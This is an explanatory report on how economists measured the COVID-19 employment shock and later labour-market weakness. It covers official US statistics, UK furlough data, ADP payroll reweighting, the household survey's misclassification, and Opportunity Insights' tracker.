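# Measuring the COVID-19 Shock to Employment with Large Datasets and AI

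## The pandemic job shock and the figures that tracked it

The COVID-19 employment shock was the sudden loss of work in early 2020, when governments closed businesses to slow a new coronavirus and many customers stayed away by choice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19* (2021), US employers shed 22.1 million jobs between January and April 2020, which left payrolls at 86% of their earlier level. Governments publish most employment statistics monthly, so for several weeks that spring nobody knew how many people had lost work. Economists turned to faster data that private companies already held, and used machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to make sense of it. They often wanted a nowcast, which is an estimate of a current figure before the official one is published.

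After chatbots that can write and program reached the public in late 2022, economists used the same kinds of data for a harder task than tracking the pandemic's shock to employment. They tried to work out how much of the weak hiring since then comes from AI and how much from the pandemic's after-effects. For both tasks they need the official figures, at least to check their own.

### The collapse and the recovery

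When the virus arrived, the US economy had been growing for 128 months, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calls the longest expansion on record. Unemployment was 3.5%. The first sign of trouble was a rise in jobless claims, the applications people make for unemployment insurance, from 211,000 in the week ending 7 March to 282,000 the week after. Claims then reached 3.3 million and 6.9 million in the following two weeks, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020).

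The job market hit its low point in April 2020. Employers cut 20.5 million jobs that month and unemployment rose to 14.7%, the highest rate in a series that goes back to 1948, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020). Leisure and hospitality, the industry that includes restaurants and hotels, lost 47% of its jobs in one month. Unemployment reached 21.2% among people without a high school diploma and 8.4% among those with a bachelor's degree or more.

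Of the 23.1 million unemployed, 18.1 million reported being on temporary layoff, and many soon returned to work. Payrolls grew by 2.8 million in May and 4.8 million in June. Then the rebound slowed, infections surged again in the autumn, and employers ended the year with 10 million fewer jobs than in February. In June 2021 they were still 6.5 million short, according to the Congressional Research Service, with unemployment at 5.9%. Beach (2022), in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*, reported that both payrolls and the unemployment rate had returned to their February 2020 levels in July 2022, after 29 months.

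By then employers were struggling to find staff. The job openings rate, vacancies as a share of all jobs filled and unfilled, rose from 4.8% in January 2021 to 7.5% in March 2022 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). That month the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates to bring down inflation. Higher borrowing costs discourage firms from expanding, and the openings rate fell to 4% by December 2025.

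The slowdown since then has been very different from 2020. In October 2026, monthly layoffs were 1% of employment, close to the lowest on record, but the hiring rate was only 3.4%. Most people with jobs keep them, but those without one wait longer for an opening. Payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month over the year before November 2026, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Forecasters expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that November, but employers cut 6,000, and unemployment was 4%, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Rugaber (2026) noted in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* that the central bank had raised its interest rate in September for the first time in three years.

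### Furlough, and why European unemployment barely moved

Several European governments paid employers to keep idle staff on the payroll. Germany did this through *Kurzarbeit* (short-time work), a scheme much older than the pandemic, and France had a similar one. The UK hurriedly created the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, which let employers send staff home on furlough and claim up to 80% of their wages from the state. It supported 11.7 million jobs at 1.3 million employers and cost £70 billion, according to *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (CJRS) final evaluation July 2023* (2024) by HMRC, the UK tax authority, which ran the scheme. The number of British jobs on furlough peaked at 8.9 million on 8 May 2020, the day the BLS announced 14.7% unemployment in the US.

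British unemployment barely moved at first because furloughed workers still had an employer. Statisticians counted a furloughed waiter in Leeds as employed but a waiter in Ohio whose restaurant had promised to call him back as unemployed, although neither was working and both expected to return. The gap between the two countries' unemployment rates in spring 2020 therefore reflects differences in policy as much as in lost work, so hours worked make a fairer comparison.

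HMRC's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme statistics* (2020) show that 90% of the employees who left furlough between April and July 2020 were still on the same payroll in August. That figure probably overstates how many jobs furlough saved, since the people who came off it first tended to work where business had revived first. Employers still had 1.16 million jobs on furlough when the scheme closed on 30 September 2021, according to HMRC's *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme statistics* (2021).

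HMRC's final evaluation estimates that the scheme directly protected about 4 million jobs, far fewer than the 11.7 million it supported. HMRC could count the larger number from employers' claims, but evaluators had to estimate the smaller one because no record shows how many of those jobs would have disappeared without the money.

### What each official statistic measures

Four US series do most of the work in this field.

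| Series | What it counts | Period it covers | Example of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Employment Statistics (CES), the employer survey | Jobs on payrolls | The pay period that includes the 12th of the month | April 2020 figures came out on 8 May |
| Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey | People, by whether they work or want work | One week, 12–18 April in that case | Also 8 May |
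| Jobless claims | Applications for unemployment insurance | One week, ending on a Saturday | Week ending 4 April 2020 came out on 9 April |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Vacancies, hires, quits and layoffs | One month | October 2026 figures came out on 1 December |

The CES counts a worker as employed if an employer paid them for any part of the pay period. Over 40% of businesses pay fortnightly, so somebody who lost a job a few days into the period still appears as employed. The survey also cannot detect firms opening or closing in real time, so the BLS uses a model that assumes a fairly steady relation between business openings and closures. That relation broke down in April 2020, and the Bureau had to change the model. It also revises its figures as late replies come in, sometimes by a lot. Its first estimate of the March 2020 loss was 701,000 jobs, its second 881,000,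 and its later figure about 1.7 million. Revisions matter in calmer times too. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions had cut the figures for the previous two months by 78,000 jobs.

Wage data from the same survey can also mislead. Average hourly earnings jumped by $1.34 to $30.01 in April 2020, as employment collapsed. Few people had received a raise that large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said much of the increase came from low-paid workers dropping out of the average. Economists call this a composition effect, meaning that an average changes because different people are in it.

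The unemployment rate comes from the CPS, whose interviewers ask people what they did in a given week and classify them as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. To count as unemployed, a person must have looked for work in the past four weeks or be on temporary layoff. In April 2020 that rule left out 9.9 million people who wanted a job, most of whom had not been looking. Interviewers also stopped visiting homes, and the response rate fell by about 13 percentage points to 70%. They recorded many people whose workplace had closed as employed but absent, although the BLS had told them to record these people as temporarily laid off. The BLS estimated that correct classification would have raised the unemployment rate by almost 5 percentage points. It left the answers as recorded, as it normally does.

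Jobless claims are the fastest of the four series and the crudest. They count applications, so they miss workers who do not qualify or never apply, and they don't measure hiring. In 2020 the Labor Department used claims as a stand-in for the number of people drawing benefits. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, objected that state backlogs had made that number sometimes too high and sometimes too low, according to WHYY's *GAO says weekly unemployment benefits report flawed*.

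Seasonal adjustment caused a subtler problem. In the week ending 4 April, the raw number of claims rose by 187,538, but the adjusted headline number fell by 261,000. The Department of Labor expects claims to rise by 7.2% in that week and adjusts for it. The correction amounts to several thousand claims in an ordinary year, but with six million people applying, it came to 432,645, more than twice the total number of claims in the same week of 2019.

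JOLTS is published after the other surveys, but it counts hires, layoffs and other departures separately, while the others combine them. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), in a year when payrolls typically grew by tens of thousands a month. Payrolls grew so little because nearly as many people left jobs as were hired. Payroll totals alone do not show whether a weak month came from more layoffs or fewer hires, a distinction that matters to an economist who suspects that AI is closing off entry-level jobs.

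### Why monthly surveys fell behind

By Thursday 2 April 2020, two weeks of unemployment claims added up to nearly 10 million. The next morning the BLS announced that employers had cut 701,000 jobs in March. The Bureau's commissioner, Beach (2020), pointed out in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* that the survey's reference dates came before many of the closures. The monthly change in the CES is the difference between two snapshots, and the March snapshot was taken just too early to capture the effect of those closures. The April snapshot appeared five weeks later, long after Congress had passed a relief package of about $2 trillion.

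Researchers filled the gap with four main kinds of substitute data. Payroll companies record whom their clients pay each payday and how much, so economists with access to those records could estimate the fall in employment almost week by week. Job advertisements show employers' plans, and their wording includes details that no survey collects, such as whether a job allows remote work. Internet searches for phrases like "file for unemployment" rise when people are about to claim benefits. People also announce losing a job on social media, sometimes on the same day.

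These sources are fast, but nobody designed them to represent the workforce. They do not randomly sample employers or the unemployed, since they cover only groups such as a payroll company's clients or people who post about being laid off. Researchers use the slow official surveys to correct for who is missing.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

Counting lost jobs is easier than finding out what caused the losses. That requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the event. HMRC needed one to get from 11.7 million jobs to 4 million.

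To see how researchers build one, suppose a town has two occupations, and new accounting software goes on sale at the end of Year 2.

| Jobs in the town | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 1,030 | 1,000 | 880 |
| Plumbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 |

Bookkeepers lost 120 jobs after the software arrived, but the software probably didn't cause all of those losses. Plumbers, whom accounting software doesn't replace, lost 50 jobs in the same year. If bookkeepers would also have lost 50 jobs without the software, the counterfactual is 950 bookkeepers, and the estimated effect of the software is 880 − 950 = −70. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a less affected group (−50) from the change in the affected group (−120).

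The method works only if jobs in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the software, and the Year 1 figures cast doubt on that. Bookkeepers lost 30 jobs between Year 1 and Year 2, before the software existed, while plumbers lost none. A gap that is already changing before the event is called a pre-trend. If bookkeeping would have kept losing 30 jobs a year, the software accounts for 40 of the lost jobs, not 70.

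Pre-trends are unusually hard to read in data from the pandemic years because almost nothing was on its normal path. The US openings rate of 4.6% in October 2026 is 2.9 points below its March 2022 level but only 0.2 points below its January 2021 level. A researcher who measures from the peak of the hiring boom will find a decline in nearly everything.

Now suppose interest rates also rose in Year 3, and that many bookkeepers work for property firms, which borrow heavily. If the rise eliminated 25 more bookkeeping jobs than plumbing jobs, the software's share drops from 40 to 15. Interest rates are a confounder here, a cause that changes alongside the one under study and can be mistaken for it. Similarly, in the real case, the Federal Reserve began raising rates about eight months before the first widely used chatbot appeared, and office work had been moving into people's homes. The usual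 remedy is to compare similar groups, such as bookkeepers and other staff at the same firms, because their employers face the same borrowing costs.

Real labour markets have hundreds of occupations, and a researcher who picks two by hand may be suspected of choosing the pair that gave the desired result. Researchers therefore use an exposure score, which rates how much of an occupation's work a given technology could do. Say bookkeepers score 0.8 and plumbers 0.1. If the original gap of 70 jobs per 1,000 reflects exposure, and the effect grows in proportion to the score, each extra 0.1 means 10 more jobs lost per 1,000. Receptionists, who score 0.5, should then have lost about 90 jobs per 1,000. If they lost 40, fewer than the plumbers, something other than exposure probably caused the bookkeepers' losses.

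A score of this kind rates what a technology could do, even if employers have never bought it. It can also be a poor match for what happens. Finance and professional services are among the industries where AI seems most likely to replace people, yet Irwin found that they supplied much of the growth in US job openings in October 2026.

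## Estimating employment from payroll records

Automatic Data Processing (ADP), the largest payroll company in the United States, handles pay for about 26 million workers, roughly a fifth of private employment. Economists at the Federal Reserve were already using its records to estimate employment before the pandemic. *The US Labor Market during the Beginning of the Pandemic Recession* (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest version of their method and reports that private employers paid 21% fewer people in late April than in mid-February. Nearly every step in the calculation involved a choice, and one of those choices changes the estimate by more than ten million jobs.

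### What the records contain

ADP gave the researchers two anonymised files. The business file has an entry for every client in every pay period, with the client's industry and two head counts. Paid employment counts people who received a paycheck. Active employment counts everyone the client still lists as an employee, including those on unpaid leave or temporary layoff. The worker file follows individuals and lists their age, sex, state, wage and employer. It overrepresents businesses with at least 50 employees, so the researchers took their totals from the business file and used the worker file to identify who had lost work.

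The ADP sample is very large, but Crane and Kurz (2020) stressed in *Tracking Labor Market Developments during the COVID-19 Pandemic* that it is not a probability sample, in which each employer has a known chance of selection. Firms choose to hire ADP, and those that do are slightly more likely to be large or in manufacturing. Crane and Kurz also found regional differences when they compared ADP with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), a near-complete official count of jobs. The Northeast had 28% of ADP's workers but 18% of the jobs in the QCEW, while the South had 29% of ADP's workers and 35% of the jobs.

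Outsiders cannot easily check such work. The researchers needed a contract with ADP, which reviewed the paper before release to protect its clients' privacy and its own commercial information. Readers have to judge the results from the published tables and comparisons with other data.

### Turning paydays into weeks

Of the workers in ADP's data, 23% are paid weekly, 55% every two weeks, 18% twice a month and 4% monthly. To put these pay schedules on one calendar, the researchers counted, for every Saturday, how many people each business employed in the pay period that included that day. The CES uses the same method, but for only one pay period a month. The researchers assumed that staffing changes only when a new pay period starts, and for weeks without a payday they used the figure from the next payday.

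Suppose a bakery with 50 staff pays fortnightly and lays off 10 of them in week 3.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paychecks issued | none due | 50 | none due | 50 | none due | 40 |
| Researchers' weekly series | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The ten bakers worked for part of the period that ended in week 4, so they received a last paycheck then. The loss first appears in the payroll in week 6, and the filling rule moves it back to week 5, which is still two weeks late. A delay of this size hardly affects an estimate of the total fall in employment, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether layoffs began before or after a state ordered restaurants to close.

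Employers that pay every two weeks do not all pay in the same week, which makes the raw series jagged. The researchers smoothed it by plotting a two-week trailing average. The worker file let them improve on this by building separate indexes for people paid weekly, in even weeks and in odd weeks, and then combining the three.

The most recent week is always the least reliable, because only the weekly payers and about half of the fortnightly ones have reported. *Tracking Labor Market Developments during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2020), an April forerunner of the main paper, estimated the missing data from the usual relation between early and final figures. That relation broke down as employment collapsed, so the first estimates for the weeks of March were generally too high, and the adjustment did worse than at any time since 2005. Revisions after the second reading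 were small, so a researcher could reasonably wait a week before publishing, or mark the newest figure as provisional.

### Reweighting to match the economy

Reweighting gives under-represented groups more influence, so that a lopsided sample matches known totals. Cajner and colleagues divided businesses into cells by industry and by six size bands, from 1–19 employees up to 500 or more. They took the true number of jobs in each cell from the Census Bureau's Statistics of U.S. Businesses for 2017, the latest year available. The weight for cell j is

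wⱼ = Nⱼ / Aⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of jobs in that cell in the whole economy and Aⱼ is the number at ADP's clients in the week ending 15 February 2020. Estimated employment in week t is then

Eₜ = Σⱼ wⱼ × (jobs at ADP's clients in cell j in week t)

and the percentage fall is the change in E since 15 February.

Here is a made-up economy of 1,000 jobs with only two cells, in which the payroll company has too many large clients.

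| | Small firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the economy | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Jobs at clients, February | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Weight | 6 | 2 | |
| Jobs at clients, April | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Weighted jobs, April | 420 | 360 | 780 |

Employment at the clients fell from 300 to 250, or 17%. The weighted estimate fell from 1,000 to 780, or 22%, because small firms lost a larger share of their staff and are underrepresented in the raw data.

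The weights have to stay fixed during the shock, as they did in the paper. If a researcher recalculated them in April from the clients' reduced payrolls, the weight for small firms would be 600 / 70, and the estimate would again be 600 / 70 × 70 = 600 jobs, which hides the entire fall.

Choosing the population to match is harder because some of ADP's clients are whole firms, while others are single branches or units that signed their own contracts. The researchers treated them all as firms. When they treated them as individual workplaces and took the weights from the QCEW, the estimated fall in employment by late April grew from 20.6% to 22.5%, a difference of roughly 2.5 million jobs. Small units carry more weight in the workplace version, and they shrank the most. They also recovered faster, so by late June the two estimates differed by only about a percentage point. Adding a seventh size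 band for firms with over 1,000 employees changed the total by less than half a percent of February employment.

Reweighting corrects only for the characteristics used to define the cells. It assumes, for example, that a 30-person restaurant that uses ADP behaved like a 30-person restaurant that does not. The reweighted sample also still has too many workers from the Northeast, so if employment fell further there than elsewhere, the national employment estimate would be too low. Adding region to the cells would address that, but some cells would then have so few clients that changes at individual firms would have a large effect on the total.

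### Treating missing paychecks as closures

The earlier April paper measured employment growth only among businesses that appeared in the data in two consecutive weeks. This protects the estimate when ADP gains or loses clients, but it is a serious flaw in a shutdown because a restaurant that closes drops out of the calculation instead of counting as a loss of all its jobs. The paper estimated that 18 million paid jobs had been lost by 4 April, and that closures and missing start-ups might add another 5 to 10 million.

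In the main paper, the researchers counted a business as shut down if it issued no paychecks in a week when they expected some from its past pattern, and as reopened if paychecks resumed. By this measure, closures net of new and reopened businesses had reduced employment by 3.7% of its February level by 4 April. That was just under 5 million jobs, at the bottom of the range the researchers had guessed. By 25 April, businesses that stayed open had cut 15.8% of all February jobs, and businesses that closed at some point accounted for another 6.4%. New and reopened businesses added back 1.7%.

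A firm that switches to another payroll company also stops issuing paychecks through ADP, so the rule counts it as shut down, just as it would a bankrupt firm. The researchers noted a similar problem with new entrants, some of which were existing firms that had just signed up with ADP. In their table, "shut-down" firms had already removed 0.6% of employment by 7 March, before most closures, and "new" firms had added 0.5%, which suggests how much of this churn is routine. A sensible check would be to apply the same rule to an ordinary year and subtract the result.

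Many of the April closures were temporary. By late June, firms that had closed had regained about a third of their employment. The typical reopened business had 86% of its February staff, and in almost half of reopened businesses, at least 90% of workers had worked there in February.

The BLS faced the same problem that month, when its own model of openings and closures broke down. Its April estimate included some of the closures that businesses had reported, which it normally leaves out (BLS, *Frequently asked questions*, 2020).

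### Why they dropped seasonal adjustment

Builders and farms hire in spring, and shops hire before Christmas. Statisticians normally remove these seasonal movements to show the underlying trend. The April forerunner adjusted its weekly series for them, but the main paper did not, which the researchers attributed to the extreme size of the employment changes. They compared each week's employment with the level on 15 February.

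Multiplicative seasonal adjustment, which corrects by a percentage, poses the same danger here as it did for jobless claims in those weeks, when the correction grew sharply along with the claims. In April 2020 BLS switched the household-survey series that had behaved abnormally to additive adjustment, which adds or subtracts a fixed number whatever the level.

Without seasonal adjustment, the data understate the job losses, because employers would normally have been adding workers between February and April. The error is small next to a fall of a fifth in ten weeks, and Crane and Kurz reported that their results held up with adjustment. Skipping the adjustment would be a bad choice for a study covering a whole year, or for 2026, when employers add or cut tens of thousands of jobs a month and seasonal hiring would hide changes that small.

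### Three answers for April 2020

Cajner and colleagues converted their percentages into numbers of jobs by multiplying them by total private employment in February. They then compared pay periods that matched those of the CES.

| Change in private jobs (millions) | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, people paid | −1.2 | −23.9 | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| ADP, people on the books | −0.7 | −13.1 | +1.6 | +4.4 |
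| Employer survey (CES) | −1.0 | −18.9 | +3.7 | +5.4 |

The CES figure for April is lower than the widely reported loss of 20.5 million jobs because it excludes government jobs and is not seasonally adjusted.

The two ADP figures for April differ by 10.8 million, although they use the same clients, weights and weeks. The difference is the number of people whom employers kept on the books but did not pay. Whether these people were "employed" depends on the definition, as the examples of five restaurant workers show.

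| Worker in April 2020 | ADP, paid | ADP, on the books | Employer survey | Household survey, if recorded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook still making takeaways | Employed | Employed | Employed | Employed |
| Manager sent home on full pay until reopening | Employed | Employed | Employed | Unemployed, on temporary layoff |
| Waiter sent home unpaid, restaurant still open for takeaways | Not employed | Employed | Not employed | Unemployed, on temporary layoff |
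| Waiter sent home unpaid, restaurant paying nobody | Not employed | Not employed | Not employed | Unemployed, on temporary layoff |
| Dishwasher dismissed for good, not looking for work | Not employed | Not employed | Not employed | Outside the labour force |

Both waiters have suffered the same loss, but the on-the-books measure counts them differently. ADP cannot see who remains on the books of a business that issues no paychecks, so the researchers set that business's active employment to zero. Crane and Kurz attributed about 40% of the fall in active employment to closures, compared with 16% of the fall in paid employment. The 13.1 million therefore includes many people whose employers meant to take them back. It also misses some who had lost their jobs permanently, since employers can be slow to remove former staff from the system.

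The April forerunner predicted that active employment would behave like employment in the household survey, but it didn't. Household-survey employment fell by 22.4 million in April. That survey also covers government workers and the self-employed, but the bigger reason for the difference, shown in the table, is that it counts people on temporary layoff as unemployed even if they are still on a payroll.

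Paid employment uses nearly the same definition as the CES, so the gap of 5 million between them needs another explanation. Crane and Kurz thought their estimates might capture closures more cleanly than the Bureau's, but said both could be wrong in many ways. Later evidence supports the Bureau's estimate. The ADP estimate implies that private employers stopped paying 25.1 million people in March and April. The Congressional Research Service, using revised official data, puts job losses between January and April at 22.1 million, including government jobs. ADP's paid count probably overstated the loss by a few million. The choice of weights cannot explain this, since the workplace version gives an even larger fall, but the surplus of workers in the Northeast might.

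The paid measure is better for studying lost income. The on-the-books measure is more useful for estimating how many people might return quickly, as long as the researcher accounts for how it treats closed businesses. Reporting only one of them would have hidden the fact that in April employers still had millions of people on their books whom they had stopped paying.

### The household survey's furlough error

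Furloughed workers also caused errors in the CPS, which counted many of them as employed but absent. This happened because many interviewers entered "other reasons" instead of "on layoff" when recording why someone with a job had done no work that week.

BLS estimated the size of the error by comparing that category with its usual level.

1. In April 2020, 8.1 million employed people were absent all week for "other reasons".
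2. The average for April in 2016–2019 was 620,000, which leaves an excess of about 7.5 million.
3. Moving those people to the unemployed raises that group from 22.5 million to 30.0 million.
4. The labour force stays at 155.8 million, because it includes both the employed and the unemployed.
5. The unemployment rate becomes 30.0 / 155.8, or about 19.2%, against an official 14.4%.

These figures are not seasonally adjusted, so the official rate here is 14.4% rather than the published 14.7%. Adding the excess to the adjusted figures gives 19.5%.

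This is the largest possible error under the Bureau's approach. BLS's *Update on the misclassification that affected the unemployment rate* (2020) explains that the calculation treats the entire excess as misclassified and assumes that everyone in it expected to be recalled and could have gone back to work. Some people, such as restaurant owners whose businesses had closed, belonged in the category and were correctly counted as employed. If only half of the excess were misclassified, the unemployment rate would have been 16.8%.

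BLS could not just correct the answers. Because interviewers had entered the wrong code, they never asked the follow-up questions that decide whether someone counts as unemployed, so BLS would have had to guess the replies. It also worried that changing data by hand would look like manipulation. Brookings' *Who are the potentially misclassified in the employment report* (2020) used the survey's individual records to follow the same people into May and found that many then reported a different status. This is consistent with a coding error, although some may really have changed status during a turbulent month.

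BLS emailed interviewers more detailed instructions before the April survey, and supervisors went over them by conference call before the May one. The error shrank, but in May the excess was still 4.9 million, and correcting for it would have raised the unemployment rate from 13.3% to 16.4%. The Bureau noted that unemployment rose in April and fell in May with or without the correction. The official rate fell by only 1.4 percentage points between the two months, compared with 3.1 for the fully corrected rate, because the survey had missed some of the earlier job losses.

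### Who lost work

Cajner and colleagues used the worker file to sort people into five equal groups by their hourly wage in early February, treating salaried staff as working 40 hours a week. The bottom group earned less than $13.50 an hour and the top group more than $32.45. They kept those boundaries fixed because, if they had re-sorted people each week, better-paid workers would have moved into the bottom group as the lowest-paid dropped off payrolls, making that group's losses look smaller.

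Employment in the bottom group fell by 37% between early March and late April, and in the top group by nearly 10%. In late June the shortfalls were about 20% and 4%. Employment fell more for women than for men, about 22% against 18%, which was unusual because past recessions hit male-dominated industries such as construction hardest.

In early April, workers in the lowest-paid group were 21.5 percentage points less likely than those in the highest-paid group to be on the payroll of their February employer. Low-paid people often work in restaurants and shops, which closed, but industry and firm size explain only 2.4 points of this gap. The researchers measured this with a regression, a statistical method that compares workers who are alike in chosen respects, and found a gap of 19.1 points among workers in the same industry and size of firm. Taking account of age as well reduced it to 16.5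 points, since younger workers earn less and lost their jobs more often.

The cause of the rest of the gap is unclear. The industry categories were broad, and the regression did not include occupation. A hotel's cleaners and accountants belong to the same industry and employer, but only the accountants can work from home. A researcher with data on job titles could probably explain more of the gap.

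### Why average pay rose when individual pay did not

Average base wages in the ADP data rose more than 6% between February and April 2020, in line with the jump in the official earnings figures. Base wages are contracted rates, excluding overtime and bonuses, so long hours cannot explain it. The rise came from the same composition effect that lifted the official figures.

If 100 workers earn $14 an hour and another 100 earn $34, their average wage is $24. With losses like those in the ADP data, 37 of the low-paid workers and 10 of the high-paid ones would lose their jobs.

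| | On $14 | On $34 | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 100 workers | 100 workers | $24.00 |
| April | 63 workers | 90 workers | $25.76 |

The average has risen by 7%, and nobody has had a raise.

To remove the effect, the researchers calculated the wage change from one pay period to the next for each worker present in both. They averaged those changes and multiplied the averages together week by week to form an index, a procedure called chain-weighting. In the example, the wages of the workers who stayed don't change, so the index doesn't move. In the real data it barely moved, and the whole 6% rise was due to the change in who was working.

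Average hours can mislead in the same way. BLS reported that average weekly hours rose by 0.1 in April 2020, although they fell by 2.1 in manufacturing and 1.3 in construction. Many part-time workers had left the payrolls, and the people who remained worked longer weeks on average.

A flat wage index still hides pay cuts and freezes. Among workers with the same employer in March and June, 6.2% took a cut in base pay, compared with 1.6% in 2019. At firms that normally review pay in those months, 58% of workers had their wages frozen, compared with 36% the year before. Pay cuts were most common among high earners, unlike job losses, which were most common among low earners. The index also includes only workers who appear in two consecutive pay periods, so it would miss somebody who was laid off in April and rehired in June on a lower wage.

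### Private payroll figures in 2025 and 2026

ADP publishes its own monthly estimate, the National Employment Report, which is separate from the researchers' series. In 2020 ADP produced the report with the forecasting firm Moody's to predict the official figure. It now works with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and ADP (2026) calls the report an independent measure of the labour market. The report is therefore no longer meant to predict the official figure, although news coverage often treats a gap between the two as a failed forecast.

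The ADP report appears a few days before the official figures. In autumn 2026 the two gave quite different impressions. *Private sector added 86,000 jobs in October, above expectations, ADP says* (Kazin, 2026) and *Private sector added 76,000 jobs in November, below expectations, ADP says* (Kazin, 2026) reported the ADP estimates, and *Jobs Report* (Money Tracker Daily, 2026) listed the official figures.

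| Month (2026) | ADP, private jobs | BLS, all jobs outside farming |
|---|---|---|
| September | 86,000 after revision | 60,000, revised to 3,000 |
| October | 86,000, revised to 67,000 | 165,000, revised to 144,000 |
| November | 76,000 | −6,000 |

The BLS column includes government jobs, so public-sector hiring and firing may explain some of the disagreement. A proper comparison would use the BLS figure for private employers alone. Even so, the ADP report of 2 December did not show the fall that BLS announced two days later. A change of 19,000 is less than 0.02% of private jobs, so the revisions are less alarming than they look. Neither source can reliably measure movements that small, and a single month of either is not enough to support an argument.

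ADP also publishes a weekly update, the NER Pulse, three times a month. ADP Research (2026) describes it as a four-week average of job changes, released with a two-week lag so that more payrolls can arrive. ADP revises these estimates too. It first estimated a gain of 6,500 jobs a week for the four weeks to 24 January 2026, but a month later a table in ADP (2026) showed 7,250 for the same period.

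The largest revisions come once a year, when ADP reweights its series to match the QCEW. The January 2026 revision used QCEW data through March 2025, according to ADP's release in Athens CEO, *Private Sector Employment Increased by 22,000 Jobs in January* (2026). ADP said it would also start using the newest QCEW data as they came out. The revised series, in FRED's *Total Nonfarm Private Payroll Employment* (2026), shows private employers adding 771,000 jobs in 2024 and 398,000 in 2025. AllMind AI's *ADP Employment Report Massively Revised to 2010 with Huge Erratic Differences* reported that the revision lowered the cumulative total by about 2.5 million jobs and raised the gain for June to December 2025 from 131,000 to 345,000. That article is an automated summary, so its figures are best recalculated from ADP's historical files before use. Routine monthly revisions that winter were much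 smaller. ADP (2026) changed its November 2025 estimate from −32,000 to −29,000 and its December estimate from 41,000 to 37,000.

BLS also matches its employer survey, the CES, to the QCEW every year, so its past corrections can be compared with those of the Federal Reserve's ADP series. Crane and Kurz listed both for 2008–2017. Ignoring direction, the average correction was about 316,000 jobs for the CES and 469,000 for the ADP series. The CES was usually closer to the QCEW, but the ADP series was closer in 2009 and 2010, around the end of a deep recession. Much of the CES's accuracy in normal years comes from its model of business openings and closures. Without that model, its average error would have been about 674,000 jobs. The model is weakest in a recession, as April 2020 showed.

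Both series are matched to the same census in a yearly revision, so their agreement afterward is no evidence that either is right. It is more useful to test whether ADP's early figures improve forecasts of the final official ones. Crane and Kurz did this with monthly data from 2007 to 2018. Adding the ADP series to a model that already included professional forecasts and other indicators reduced the typical error from 84,000 jobs to 80,000. This gain is modest, and they tested the model on the same months they used to fit it, which tends to overstate the improvement.

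ADP Research explains that the National Employment Report relies heavily on active employment because, in normal conditions, it is less volatile and closer to the census. In April 2020, that measure captured only 13.1 million of the 23.9 million people who had stopped receiving pay. If employers furloughed workers on that scale again, the report could miss much of the loss, so economists would also need the count of paid workers.

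For monthly totals, payroll records supplement the official survey. They provide much more detail, because they link each worker's age and wage to an employer and follow workers and employers over time. The CES cannot do that, and the CPS interviews far fewer people. Economists have since used ADP's records to study whether AI is reducing the employment of young workers. In 2020, other economists used data from scheduling software for small businesses, of which the ADP worker file has limited coverage.

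## Combining company datasets to see local and low-wage job losses

ADP's records stayed private, so outsiders could not rerun the Federal Reserve economists' calculations. Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, wanted figures that anyone could download, with enough detail to follow a single county. In spring 2020 it launched the Economic Tracker, a free website that turns the records of several companies into weekly series on spending, business revenue, job advertisements and employment. In *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, Chetty, Friedman and Stepner (2020) explain how they built the tracker and use it to work out why so many low-paid people lost their jobs. Chetty and colleagues published the final version in 2024.

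### Turning private records into public series

Three companies supplied the employment data. Paychex handles payroll for about 670,000 small and medium-sized businesses and pays 8% of private-sector workers. Intuit offers payroll with its QuickBooks accounting software, mostly to firms with fewer than 20 employees. Earnin is an app that lets people draw wages before payday, so its users tend to be low-paid, with a median wage of $14.98 an hour in January 2020. Earnin also records each workplace's ZIP code (postal district), which lets researchers study areas much smaller than a county.

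People often join or leave Earnin when their job situation changes, which distorts any count of its users. Chetty and colleagues therefore dropped the first and last 32 weeks of each user's records and used the data only for March to September 2020.

The tracker publishes percentage changes from the average for 4–31 January 2020, not numbers of workers. If the payroll companies paid 2,000 people in a county that January and 1,500 in April, readers see −25% but not how much business the companies do there. Seven-day moving averages smooth out daily swings. The team also removed seasonal patterns from the spending data by comparing each week with the same week of 2019. It didn't adjust the employment data this way because the 2019 employment records were incomplete, and seasonal swings in employment are only about a tenth as large as those in spending.

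To protect clients, the team hid any group for which the Paychex data covered fewer than 150 employees in January 2020. US securities rules restrict what listed companies can disclose, so the team also merged the Paychex and Intuit data into one series using undisclosed weights. Readers can repeat any analysis that starts from the published files, but they cannot check how the data were merged.

The tracker groups jobs by wage, whereas the ADP researchers grouped workers. Its lowest group contains jobs that pay less than a limit, which was $13.10 an hour in January 2020 and rises with inflation. Someone who gets a raise from $13 to $15 can therefore leave this group without losing a job. In December 2021, the number of low-wage jobs was still about 20% below its January 2020 level, and the team estimated that raises explained 7.7 percentage points of the gap.

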